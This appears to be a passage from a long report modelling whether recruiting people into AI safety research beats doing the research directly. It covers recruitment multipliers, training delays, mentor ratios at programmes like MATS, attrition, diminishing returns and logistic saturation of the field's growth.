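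The 60% therefore leaves the recruiters' share wide open. On a generous reading, everyone in that 60% would have stayed out of the field without the programmes. On a stingier one, a programme deserves a quarter of the credit as one of four influences, which makes 15% overall. Apply both to a field with the growth and attrition of the two above, where newcomers equal 29% of the membership each year. The generous reading gives r = 0.07, and a recruit's line doubles in a little over nine years. The stingy one gives r = −0.06, and the line halves in about twelve. So the same survey answer fits a field that compounds and a field that would shrink if the news stopped. (This calculation is not Bergal's, and the truth could lie outside both readings.)

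Compounding also requires recruits to become recruiters, and some do. Ryan Kidd came to AI safety through a university effective altruism group, took part in the MATS pilot, and has co-led the programme since late 2022. MATS has now had 446 fellows. But 80,000 Hours reports that most participants in Kairos's Pathfinder fellowship, which trains people to run university groups, have gone on to research roles. Their research may be excellent, but unless they also recruit, they affect r only by leaving the field.

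### What programme evaluations measure

Programmes that train newcomers know where many of their graduates went, which ought to make m easier to measure. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, audited 17 of them. None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part, and only two gave the response rate of the survey behind their results. The figures they do publish measure quite different things:

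| Programme | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | 90% | Alumni who went on to work in AI safety or security |
| MATS, all cohorts | about 80% | Alumni now working directly in AI safety or security |
| MATS, spring 2024 extension | 61% | Scholars working full time on AI safety within five months |
| BlueDot Impact | 25% | Graduates in "impactful roles" within six months |
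| AI Safety Camp | 7.9% | Participants whose careers the camp plausibly redirected |

Adding up the programmes' totals would count some people twice. Clay traced more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships and found that over 10% had gone on to another fellowship. Even the two MATS figures are not comparable with each other. MATS also found that 17% of the extension scholars had no job yet.

Only the estimate in the last row is meant to exclude people who would have joined anyway. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into project teams with a research mentor for a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned an assessment from Holton and Yagudin (2024) of Arb Research, whose directors are alumni of the camp. Of the 101 participants they traced, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, and eight of those had no earlier research experience in AI or related fields. In a separate survey, four of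 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. The rate is 1.6% if it was pivotal for none of the people who did not reply. Holton and Yagudin settled on 5–10%, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, compared with about $80,000 to fund an existing researcher for a year.

These rates imply a high multiplier. The camp takes about 100 participants a year and had two organisers. If both worked full time, each produced 2.5 to 5 new researchers a year, or 0.8 at the 1.6% rate. All of these figures are above the base case of 0.5. But m counts researchers as able as the recruiter, and Holton and Yagudin could not judge the quality of the newcomers' research. The calculation also leaves out the mentors' time. If a typical newcomer is a fifth as productive as an organiser would have been, the multiplier falls from 2.5 to 0.5. So the base case is a defensible guess, and possibly a cautious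 one.

Thomas-Walters adds that a placement makes the field bigger only if the person would not have got there otherwise and nobody equally good would have taken the job. The camp's assessment does not test this. In a 2025 survey by MATS (2026), 32 alumni credited the programme with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV and 21 with a mentor's reference. Better skills add to what the field can do. A stronger CV or a reference may only decide which of two good applicants gets the post, although it also saves the employer some work. 80,000 Hours replies that the best candidate is often far better than the second best, and that organisations sometimes struggle to fill a post at all. Thomas-Walters has found no public test of whether the field is short of people or of places to put them.

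A better study would cost little, because most programmes score their applicants and reject the large majority, so they already know who only just missed out. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing these people with those who only just got in, by checking how many in each group work full time on AI safety 18 months later. Cohorts are small, so programmes would need to pool their data. One commenter objected that a programme exists mainly for its few best participants, whom this comparison ignores. Thomas-Walters replied that the best participants are also the most likely to have found a safety job without help.

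Some recruits also end up making AI more capable. Of the 72 MATS alumni who responded to a 2024 survey, 78% were doing alignment research and 1.4% were working on capabilities. A commenter from MATS under Bergal's post gave a ratio of eight safety jobs to one in capabilities, but thought that even one to 100 might be neutral. Another commenter said that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of early efforts to get people interested in AI risk, and that counting them could make the overall record negative. Bergal replied that anyone who counts the companies must also count the movement that now worries about them. Estimating m can't settle this disagreement, because it depends on how much the companies sped up AI.

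### Adding a person and bringing one forward

Kidd replied to Thomas-Walters that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers faster, and that being the only reason someone gets hired is a secondary aim. The programme's own data fit this account. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they would otherwise have done, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% mentioned a job at a technology company outside alignment. In the 2024 alumni survey, 30% said they would have come without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters thinks such people are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, has said that he would probably have got into AI governance eventually, but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner.

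The break-even formula treats every recruit as an addition. Someone who arrives six months early contributes, at most, six extra months. With the base-case training delay and attrition, the two compare as follows:

| Timeline (T) | Work from one added recruit | Work from bringing one forward by six months | Number brought forward to equal one addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.95 years | 0.46 years | 2 |
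| 3 years | 1.8 | 0.42 | 4 |
| 5 years | 3.3 | 0.34 | 10 |
| 10 years | 5.9 | 0.21 | 28 |
| 20 years | 8.5 | 0.08 | 111 |

The third column falls because people who start earlier also tend to leave earlier, so on a long timeline the programme has mostly shifted their careers earlier. A programme that uses one organiser-year to get ten people to start six months earlier has an effective m of about 1 on a five-year timeline and less than 0.1 on a 20-year one.

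Short timelines weaken the case for recruiting, but they also weaken the objection that the recruits would have come anyway. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, someone recruited now who would otherwise have joined in 2029 counts as a full addition. Anyone defending field-building on a 20-year timeline needs evidence that it brings in people who would never have come, and programmes have mostly not collected that evidence.

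### Whether building and doing compete

Field-building and direct work each supply something the other needs, although each year of work has so far been counted as only one or the other. Marius Hobbhahn's route into the field began in 2015, when someone recruiting for it handed him *Superintelligence*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written as research. Hobbhahn later worked out a research agenda during MATS and founded Apollo Research, which he says would not exist without the programme. Apollo has since hired several alumni of AI Safety Camp.

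Working researchers also do much of the training, so a field of full-time recruiters would have no mentors. MATS's mentors come from AI companies and safety institutes, and Kidd says they are volunteers and scarcer than strong fellows. In the 2024 survey, 72% of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value. They got the most from mentors with experience and time to spare, several of whom were safety researchers at the large AI companies.

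Several people who do direct work conclude that they and their colleagues should do more field-building alongside it. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, told Bergal that the two are complementary and that researchers should spend more of their time helping others into the field. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, encourages staff to take part. Part-time field-building can pay off sooner than a full-time switch. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of her year mentoring and this adds a tenth of a recruit. Her multiplier on that time is 1, and it pays off in about two years, compared with 3.2 years for a full-time recruiter with a multiplier of 0.5. Each of her first few weeks of mentoring probably achieves more than a fortieth would, because she can spend them on the most promising student she knows.

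But this argument also supports staying in research. If a researcher can bring in most of her potential recruits by mentoring part-time, the remaining 90% of her time is better spent on experiments. Bergal accepts that her experiments may also attract people by showing that there is important work to do. Policy work can also attract people. 80,000 Hours thinks that SB-1047, a California AI safety bill, was probably many policymakers' first contact with the main questions in AI governance, though recruitment was not its purpose.

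Starting with direct work also keeps more options open. 80,000 Hours, which recommends field-building, says people generally find it easier to move from direct work into field-building than the other way round. Someone unsure of her multiplier can do research first and switch later with a better idea of what to teach, although if timelines are short, the switch may come too late.

Shlegeris has watched both approaches closely and does not claim to know which is better. He described MATS and Redwood as two philosophies for getting more safety research done, with MATS training many people and Redwood doing the research itself. He thought MATS had turned out at the very least competitive, and that any rule of thumb that would have kept people from working on it early looked bad in hindsight. This is encouraging for field-builders, but people chose MATS as an example, as they did Giving What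 We Can, after it had succeeded. The next programme will also recruit into a more crowded pipeline. If the field is now short of mentors and jobs, a researcher who opens a new line of work creates room for recruits, while another introductory course may only add to the number of people waiting for them.

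## Training delays, mentors and people who leave

A new researcher may be able to run useful experiments long before she can teach anyone else to do so. The training delay, L, is the time until she starts useful direct work. The generation time, G, is the time until she can train others, so it is usually longer. Each extra year of training delay adds a year to the break-even timeline, while the generation time determines how fast the number of researchers can compound.

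### From trainee to mentor

The simplest model that separates the two delays has three stages. Trainees learn, researchers do direct work, and mentors do direct work and also train newcomers. Let R be the number of mentors one generation from now for each mentor today, counting today's mentor if she is still teaching. The number of mentors then multiplies by R every G years, so its continuous growth rate is

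ln(R)/G

If R is 2, this gives about 17% a year for a generation time of four years and 35% for two years. Halving the generation time raises the growth rate as much as raising R from 2 to 4. The next table shows how many complete generations fit into each timeline when R is 2. The table and the other calculations in this section are this report's own.

| Timeline | Generations, G = 2 | Mentors per mentor today | Generations, G = 4 | Mentors per mentor today |
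|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 years | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 years | 5 | 32 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 years | 10 | 1,024 | 5 | 32 |

When G is 4, even the single generation in the five-year row doesn't help. The new mentors are ready after four years, and if their trainees need one more year, the trainees finish just as transformative AI arrives.

The base case needs a similar correction, because the earlier compounding formula let later recruits work and recruit from the day they joined. If training takes L years, the people who start work today joined when the group was smaller by a factor of e^(−rL). Growth plus attrition has to equal the flow of new arrivals, so

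r + a = s·m·e^(−rL)

With s at 0.4, this lowers growth from 10% to about 8.4% a year. If recruits can work after L years but can recruit only after G years, growth is slower still, because some of them leave in between. The right-hand side becomes s·m·e^(−a(G−L))·e^(−rG). The table assumes that training takes one year and that people who cannot recruit yet spend all their time on direct work.

| Generation time | Growth rate (r) | Direct work from a year of recruiting, 20-year timeline |
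|---|---|---|
| No delay for later recruits | 10% | 17 years |
| 1 year | 8.4% | 12 |
| 2 years | 6.0% | 9.1 |
| 4 years | 3.1% | 6.6 |
| Recruits never recruit | −10% | 4.3 |

With a four-year generation time, compounding adds only about 50% to the first recruits' own work. But the break-even timeline is still 3.2 years, the same as if those recruits never recruited anyone, because they spend their first three working years entirely on direct work. A long generation time therefore removes most of the very large returns on long timelines without making recruitment any worse on short ones.

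### How soon recruits do useful work

In the discussion under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal claims that many recruits become useful in under a year, based on experience as a grantmaker, but gives no figures. Another commenter adds that even high-school students sometimes become useful that quickly.

The best supporting numbers come from an alumni survey MATS ran in the third quarter of 2025. Of the 30 respondents from the winter 2024–25 cohort, 22 reported at least one publication since the programme, so most had published within a year of starting. Of the 33 respondents from the summer 2025 cohort, which had barely finished, 12 reported at least one.

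However, alumni who are doing well are more likely to answer such a survey, and a paper is not necessarily useful. The fellows were also not beginners. Kidd said in a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that their median age was 27 and about 15% already had PhDs. Those with research experience did much better on average than those without. About three quarters of fellows stay on for an extension, usually six months or more, so many are still learning when their first papers appear.

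The delay is much longer if it is measured from when someone first hears about the subject. Marius Hobbhahn's route into the field began in 2015, and he started doing safety research in 2022. In between, he studied for degrees in cognitive science, computer science and machine learning, partly to prepare for it. Neel Nanda did his year of internships after an undergraduate degree. He told Bergal that the first internship was "kind of useless impact wise" and that the second was not particularly impactful, though he learned a lot from it.

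A one-year training delay is therefore reasonable for someone who can already do research and has to learn a new subject, but it is far too short for most first-year students. A recruiter who needs results within three years should look for people like the typical MATS fellow, but many such people are already applying to the field's programmes.

### Whether newcomers can train newcomers

One proposal for growing the field quickly is to have each group of newcomers mentor the next. This would make the generation time very short, and it can work when the material is fixed. For example, Max Nadeau, who now makes grants for technical safety research, once had three weeks to learn the material for a machine learning bootcamp before helping to teach it.

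Supervising original research usually takes longer to learn. SPAR, the programme run by Kairos, generally takes mentors with at least the experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS scholar. The PhD standard implies a generation time of several years, but someone could meet the MATS standard within months. Joseph Bloom, for example, was a fellow in the winter 2023–24 cohort of MATS and later co-wrote a paper as a mentor at LASR Labs. There seems to be no published count of how many MATS alumni now mentor, although this is the most important number for the model.

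In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, who described a field with many talented juniors and too few senior people to develop them. Each senior researcher can supervise only a limited number of people before the quality of supervision falls, so organisations hire people who need little of it. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Kidd mentioned managers at OpenAI with 10 to 20 people under them and one at Anthropic with 18. A growing team whose managers already supervise that many people wants new hires who can soon lead others.

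MATS has not solved this by giving each mentor more fellows. An early funding appeal from MATS described 60 scholars and 15 mentors, or four scholars each, and planned to use alumni as peer mentors. The ratio has fallen since, according to the programme's winter 2023–24 retrospective, MATS's *Summer 2025* and MATS's *Summer 2026*:

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
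| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

Some of the fall may be because several mentors now share a research group. The number of mentors grew fivefold in about two and a half years, whereas doubling every two years would have multiplied it by only 2.4. MATS probably found most of the new mentors among people who were already experienced researchers. Once it has approached most of the suitable ones, growth will depend on how quickly new researchers become mentors.

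MATS has no shortage of volunteer mentors, with 115 applicants for summer 2025. In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that MATS accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. Over roughly the same period, the acceptance rate for fellows fell from 33% to 4.3%. So MATS is limited by the number of people it trusts to supervise, as well as by the number of places it can offer. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published evidence on hiring, reports that many research fellowships accept under 3% of applicants and that many still take fewer people than they have room for. This suggests that some programmes are short of applicants they consider good enough, although according to the review, even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well.

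In the stage model, growth depends heavily on the share of fellows who become mentors. Suppose a mentor takes 1.2 fellows a year, fellows who become mentors take four years to do so, and mentors leave at the base-case rate. If a tenth of fellows become mentors, the number of mentors grows by about 1% a year. If a quarter do, it grows by 10%, and if half do, by 19%. Academia gives a rough comparison. *Mavis Program Alumni Statistics*, which covers the Mavis Fellows program for doctoral students at the University of Illinois, lists 428 graduates by May 2025, of whom 119 held faculty positions. That is just over a quarter, but another 88 were postdocs and the program did not know what 122 alumni were doing. The share of fellows who become mentors in AI safety could also be higher because a safety researcher doesn't need a faculty post to supervise someone.

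Giving each mentor more fellows would help only if the fellows still learned enough. MATS expects fellows to meet their mentors for at least an hour a week, and its research managers also meet most fellows weekly. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that a good research manager does not have to be a great researcher. Managers who take over planning and day-to-day problems could therefore let each mentor supervise more fellows, although good research managers are also hard to find.

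People also disagree about what each generation passes on. A critic of MATS in the discussion under Kidd's essay thought that the median participant had become worse over several cohorts, and that half could not explain at the end why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd called the second claim incorrect and replied that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all improved. But he accepted that many mentors now care mainly about how well someone carries out research, and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy. He sees this as an advantage, and it is one for direct work now, since most teams want people who can run experiments. But it could weaken compounding, because a fellow who learns only to carry out someone else's plan may not be able to give the next fellow a good one. This may be hard to detect in three months, since some of Teichman's interviewees said that a project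 of that length often fails to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

### How many people leave

Programmes in AI safety usually publish the share of their alumni who work in the field on a given date. An attrition rate can't be calculated from this share alone, because the remaining alumni include both people who left the field and people who never started. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says even this kind of information is scarce.

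Figures from MATS allow a rough estimate of how quickly people leave the field. In January 2026 Kidd said that 80% of fellows had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, counting some independent researchers on grants. By December, MATS put the share of pre-2026 alumni working in the field at 75%. Together these figures suggest that people left at a continuous rate of about 0.07 a year, though both are round numbers and may not measure the same thing. Alternatively, if every fellow started out in AI safety and they finished two and a half years ago on average, a rate of 0.12 would leave 75%. The true rate would be lower if some never started. The base case of 0.1 lies between these estimates.

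Neither estimate is strong evidence, because MATS's surveys provide little information about the people who did not respond. The 2024 survey put 78% of respondents in alignment research, but according to MATS it reached only 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes. The share among all those alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if every non-respondent had left, to 90%, if they had all stayed. The 2025 survey is no better for this purpose. Its breakdown by employer puts 94% of the newest group at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier AI companies, so the categories look unreliable. MATS's *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement, describes the programme's understanding of its own impact as "still more qualitative than it should be".

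Other programmes may well lose more people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives several reasons to expect this, including that some programmes are short or remote and some admit people with little commitment to AI safety. For someone who wants to break even within a few years, higher attrition makes little difference, since doubling the rate to 0.2 adds only about four months to the threshold. The effect is much larger when generations are slow. With a four-year generation time, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.15 turns growth of 3.1% a year into a decline of 1.5%.

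### Leaving to make AI more capable

Someone who leaves AI safety for finance stops contributing, but someone who leaves to build more powerful AI may also undo some of other people's work, in which case the field loses more than one person's contribution.

Few MATS alumni seem to have moved into AI capabilities work. In its 2024 survey, MATS identified three people from its first four programmes who described themselves as working on capabilities, two of whom answered too late to count in the published percentages. The label covers very different jobs, since one was on Anthropic's pretraining team and another, according to MATS, was at an incubator working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety. The survey probably caught only some of the moves, because MATS's longer-run ratio is one capabilities job for every eight in safety.

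Suppose there is one person in a capabilities job for every eight safety researchers, and each such person cancels the work of c safety researchers. The base-case multiplier then falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × (1 − c/8). The break-even timeline rises from 3.2 years to 3.6 if c is 1 and to 6.1 if c is 4. If c is above about 6.4, recruitment never breaks even.

A commenter under Bergal's post argued that c is far below 1 because so many people already work on capabilities. The commenter's invented example has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If MATS sends 500 people to each side, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. This treats progress on each side as proportional to its headcount, so one more capabilities researcher matters a tenth as much as one more safety researcher. But critics of field-building mostly worry about people who found AI companies, and an average can't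 represent their effect. Bergal expects future recruits to speed up capabilities much less than past ones may have, because AI now attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere.

A second objection in the same discussion was that the line between the two kinds of work is unclear. Making today's models reliably obedient may make them easier to sell and improve without showing how to control much more capable ones. On this view, some people counted in surveys as staying in safety are partly doing the other kind of work, and they can't be identified from their job titles.

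### Recruits whose aims stay fixed

Recruits who stay in the field can also disappoint the person who recruited them. Ryan Carey worried in *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* that recruits would not follow when leaders found better priorities. The effective altruism movement had told its members that their role was to help answer a question, but many still objected when the answer changed.

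The reply was the invented example in which a quarter of the recruits follow to a cause ten times better. Since 0.25 × 10 is 2.5, the recruits' work gains more from the better cause than it loses from the people who stay behind. In general, a change of priorities makes recruiting look better than expected if the share who follow, multiplied by the improvement, is more than 1. With a tenfold improvement, just over a tenth of them need to follow. The commenter granted that the result would reverse if 99% failed to follow, but thought such numbers implausible.

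Carey accepted much of this, and added a note to the post saying that the point did not count against Wage's argument as such. The remaining disagreement was narrower, about how many people would switch causes. Carey assumed by default that recruits do the work that seemed valuable when they joined and update their views only a little afterwards. On that assumption, a movement that attracts people with one cause should expect few of them to switch to another, and some quarrels between those who do and those who don't. Carey concluded that recruitment was "a pretty bad way to deal with uncertainty".

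Bergal thinks that before 2023 many more of the people now doing important AI safety work came through effective altruism than directly through AI safety. This suggests that many recruits to a broad movement did take up a new priority. Kidd, for example, moved from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter and then to AI risk. But this evidence covers only people who changed priorities, and nobody has counted how many did not.

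The reply also assumes that recruits do their work after priorities change, which depends on the timeline. Take the base case without compounding, and suppose that a cause ten times better appears after five years and a quarter of the recruits switch to it. On a ten-year timeline, the value of a year's recruiting rises from the equivalent of 3.0 years of work on the original cause to 5.9. On a five-year timeline it stays at 1.6, because transformative AI arrives before anyone can switch. On a short timeline, a recruiter therefore has to choose the right problem at the start, as she would if she did the work herself.

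## Diminishing returns and the limits to growth

Diminishing returns and saturation both limit growth, but critics of recruitment often conflate them. Diminishing returns mean that each extra researcher adds less to the field's output, which lowers the value of even the first recruit's work. Saturation means that each extra recruiter finds fewer willing people who have not already joined, so it mostly affects how many people the recruits go on to recruit.

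### What a later researcher adds

Suppose a field of N researchers produces N^η units of useful work a year, where η is the diminishing-returns exponent. If η is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the output. If η is 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as many people. One extra researcher adds

η·N^(η−1)

which falls as N rises whenever η is below 1. With η at 0.5, an extra person in a field of 300 adds a tenth as much as an extra person in a field of three.

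If the field grows at a continuous rate g, the value of an extra person's work falls each year at the rate

δ = (1 − η)g

This is the crowding discount. Work done t years from now is worth e^(−δt) times as much as the same work today, so a year of field-building breaks even when

m·e^(−δL)·(1 − e^(−(a+δ)(T−L)))/(a+δ) = 1

Crowding therefore has the same effect as extra attrition, except that it also reduces the value of recruits while they are still training. In the next table, g is 0.25, or 28% a year, which is within the range of estimates of the field's recent growth. The break-even figures in this section are this reference's own calculations and use the base-case multiplier, training delay and attrition unless stated otherwise.

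| Exponent (η) | Crowding discount (δ) | T* | Lowest multiplier that ever pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 years | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.075 | 3.7 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 4.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.175 | 4.9 | 0.33 |

For a typical recruiter, even strongly diminishing returns add less than two years to the threshold. The case for recruiting weakens more when the recruiter's own research is unusually good. If η is 0.5, the organiser who was twice as good at research as her graduates, with a multiplier of 0.25, never quite breaks even.

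The formula does not include the size of the field, because a larger field lowers the value of recruitment and direct work equally. People sometimes object to recruitment because AI safety already has over a thousand researchers and one more will add little, but the same applies to a year of direct work today. Growth between now and the time when the recruits work does lower the value of recruitment relative to direct work. If the field had stopped growing, δ would be zero and T* would again be 3.2 years, however low η was.

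Newcomers crowd a recruiter's students equally whether someone recruited them or they came for another reason, such as the news. Crowding matters most for compounding. In the base case, with members spending 40% of their time recruiting, a recruit's line grows at a net rate of 0.1, while crowding at η = 0.5 removes value at a rate of 0.125. The line therefore gains people every year, but the value of its yearly work slowly falls. On a 20-year timeline, a year of recruiting then yields the equivalent of 4.0 years of present-day work, compared with 17 without crowding. The break-even timeline with compounding rises from 3.9 years to 5.0.

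### Estimates of the exponent

Nobody seems to have measured η for AI safety. Growth economists use a similar exponent for research in general. In Charles Jones's 1995 growth model, it is below 1 when people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. Studies of how patents increase with research spending often find exponents around 0.5, with a wide spread. That makes 0.5 a reasonable guess, though a patent is a poor stand-in for a safety result, and a firm's research spending can rise because it pays the same people more.

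*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculates that doubling the density of computer chips at the usual rate takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Only part of this increase is due to duplicated work, so it doesn't by itself show that η is very low. Earlier researchers had also used up the easier ideas, which would have made progress harder even if the number of researchers had stayed the same. In AI safety, progress may instead get easier with time, because researchers two years from now will have more capable models to study.

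Cotton-Barratt gave another reason for diminishing returns in a 2017 foreword to the movement growth article. Larger movements spend more effort on communication and coordination, so doubling a movement's size may add much less than double the value. Cotton-Barratt also noted that people differ in how much they can contribute to a given problem, so the best community for some problems might include as many as possible of the people very well placed to help, and few others.

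If that describes AI safety, a single exponent is misleading. A hundred average newcomers who all want to run the same kind of experiment will greatly reduce the value of each other's work, but they may do little to reduce the value of someone who can start a new line of research. A recruiter who expects the field to grow quickly should be choosier and look for people whose work other newcomers will not duplicate.

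### The case for a 20% discount

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, has used a much larger discount in two published models of what field-building programmes achieve, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* and *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023). The second covers events and prizes for people already working in machine learning.

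Both models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of work done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability and at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). The models count a professor as ten scientists and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one. They reduce the value of each later year of a participant's career to account for the chance that the person has left AI research. They also discount work by 20% for every year of delay, so research done eight years from now counts for about a sixth as much as the same research done today.

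For comparison, the models include the cost of paying a researcher with ten times the average ability to work on trojans, hidden triggers that make an AI system misbehave. The Center for AI Safety considers trojans research ten times as relevant as work on adversarial robustness.

| Programme | Cost | Benefit in QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (high school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
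| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Paying a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Paying a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at a major conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
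| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

On these figures, some field-building does much better than direct work and some does much worse. The entries at the bottom depend on a fragile assumption. The social event does so well because the model assumes that everyone who attends will shift their research very slightly towards safety for many years. The Center for AI Safety estimated such shifts by asking people who run programmes and then adjusting their answers, which it described as "not a robust method" for such an important number. The Atlas estimate is also shaky, because nobody had discussed its inputs with the fellowship's main organisers, and the fellowship had aims other than technical research.

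The effect of delay is clearer in the results for students. Allowing for productivity, people leaving and the time discount cuts the estimated benefit of the Atlas Fellowship about 70-fold, and that of the summer course and the stipends about 50-fold. The student group's benefit falls only about 20-fold, because some of its members are already PhD students. The reduction is about 14-fold for the three professional programmes, whose participants can do relevant research the next day. The ranking of the student programmes mostly stays the same when the discount rate changes, but the student group comes first at very high rates and joint last at very low ones.

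In the base case, a 20% yearly discount raises T* from 3.2 to about 6.1 years. At that discount, recruitment never breaks even if the multiplier is 0.4 or less, so Wage's figure of 0.5 is only just high enough. The Center for AI Safety thought a discount as high as 30% was plausible, and at that rate a recruiter needs a multiplier above 0.65 to break even on any timeline.

Such a discount is hard to justify by crowding alone. With the field growing at 0.25, it corresponds to an η of about 0.1, so doubling the number of researchers would raise output by only 8%. The argument for the discount is that research topics often grow exponentially at first, so early researchers face little competition and can influence everyone who follows. For example, if mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour, had begun a year earlier, it might now have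 20% more researchers.

But this is a claim that early research recruits people. It may well be true of whoever wrote the first papers on a new topic. It is much less plausible for the next person to join an established team, which is the position of most people choosing between research and field-building. In their case, it would be better to count separately the recruits whom direct work attracts, as before, and use a smaller discount for crowding. The Center for AI Safety also says that shorter timelines would support a higher discount. Anyone who also uses a deadline has to leave timelines out of the discount, or they will count them twice.

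Tomasik discussed a similar discount for money. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation, said he would very likely take $10 million immediately over $20 million in five years. That implies a discount of about 15% a year, or about 10% after subtracting stock market returns. Tomasik thought this could be sensible for MIRI but not for altruistic work in general, because new neglected problems appear as old ones attract attention. A 10% discount would make a dollar in 2000 worth 17 times as much as one in 2030, and Tomasik doubted that the difference was that large.

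The same reply applies to recruits who can change topics. If a researcher joins in 2026 to work on today's most popular problem, that problem will be crowded by 2029, but she can switch to another.

Some people would reverse the sign of the discount, treating later research as more valuable than earlier research. The Center for AI Safety acknowledges the view that the best safety work will need more advanced models and better concepts than exist now. If research became 20% more valuable with each year of delay, the break-even timeline T* would fall to 2.6 years. Nobody has settled which effect is larger, and T* differs by more than three years between the two assumptions.

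### How growth levels off

Saturation changes how many people join, whatever each of them adds. The standard way to describe it is the logistic equation,

dN/dt = kN(1 − N/K)

where k is the growth rate at the start and K is the largest size the field can reach. While N is small compared with K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. When the field reaches half its maximum size, the percentage growth rate has halved. It then falls towards zero.

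Tomasik uses a short series of numbers to show what this does to the argument for haste. A movement has these sizes in successive periods:

1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36, 46, 50, 50, 50 …

and stays at 50 until the 23rd period, when the world ends. The total over all the periods is 884. Now give the movement a head start of one period, so that it begins at 2 and goes on to 4, 7 and 14 as before. The total rises to 933, a gain of only 5.5%. To someone watching the first few periods, the movement seemed to be doubling each time, so a head start looked as if it should have been worth nearly 100%.

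The gain is small because the movement would have reached 50 anyway. An early recruit gets it there sooner but does not raise the final number. Tomasik also argues that if an activist movement was growing by 50% a year in 1975, exponential reasoning would make a year of work then worth more than 190,000 years of the same work in 2005, which is absurd for nearly any movement.

Tomasik thinks even the logistic curve may overstate the benefit of an early start, since most past social movements no longer exist. Some achieved their goals, and others lost people's attention. A movement that peaks and then shrinks gains even less from an early start than one that levels off, because the extra growth doesn't last.

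Carey recalled in *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* that effective altruism's growth slowed from more than 50% a year around 2010 to about 10% a year between 2018 and 2020. When Cotton-Barratt wrote about movement growth in 2015, a rough estimate put the movement at 3,000 people, and growth to millions within 20 to 50 years seemed possible. Growing from 3,000 to a million takes 14 years at 50% a year and 61 years at 10%.

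Carey had seen similar patterns in AI safety. But a falling percentage growth rate doesn't necessarily mean that a movement is running out of people, since the rate also falls when growth is linear. Carey was also writing before ChatGPT, when far fewer people had reason to think about AI. The field has since grown by more than 20% a year on most estimates. The maximum size, K, depends on how many people would consider joining, and news about AI can increase that number.

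It is also very hard to tell from early growth where a field will level off. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* attributes this to the bracket in the logistic equation, which it calls the dampening term. Early on, the bracket is so close to 1 that a field with a low maximum looks almost the same as one with a high maximum. For example, with k = 0.25, a field of 1,100 people would initially grow 25% a year if its maximum were 10,000 and 28% a year if its maximum were 100,000. The best headcount of AI safety may have missed a third or more of the field, so nobody could tell these two cases apart.

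Real fields don't necessarily follow the logistic curve either. Growth may not slow until a group of potential recruits runs out, and then slow suddenly. The essay gives the example of new technologies, whose first users are enthusiasts. If most people adopt technologies for other reasons, data on the enthusiasts can't be used to predict how many people will eventually adopt them. Many of the people who joined AI safety before 2020 came through effective altruism and online writing about AI risk, so their numbers are a poor guide to how many ordinary machine learning engineers would join.

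### Saturation before the deadline

A deadline makes most of this uncertainty irrelevant to the decision, because the possible growth curves have little time to diverge. The next table compares the two fields just described with one that grows exponentially without limit.

| Years from now | No maximum | Maximum of 100,000 | Maximum of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,300 people | 2,300 people | 2,100 people |
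| 5 | 3,800 | 3,700 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 13,400 | 11,900 | 6,000 |
| 20 | 163,000 | 62,000 | 9,500 |

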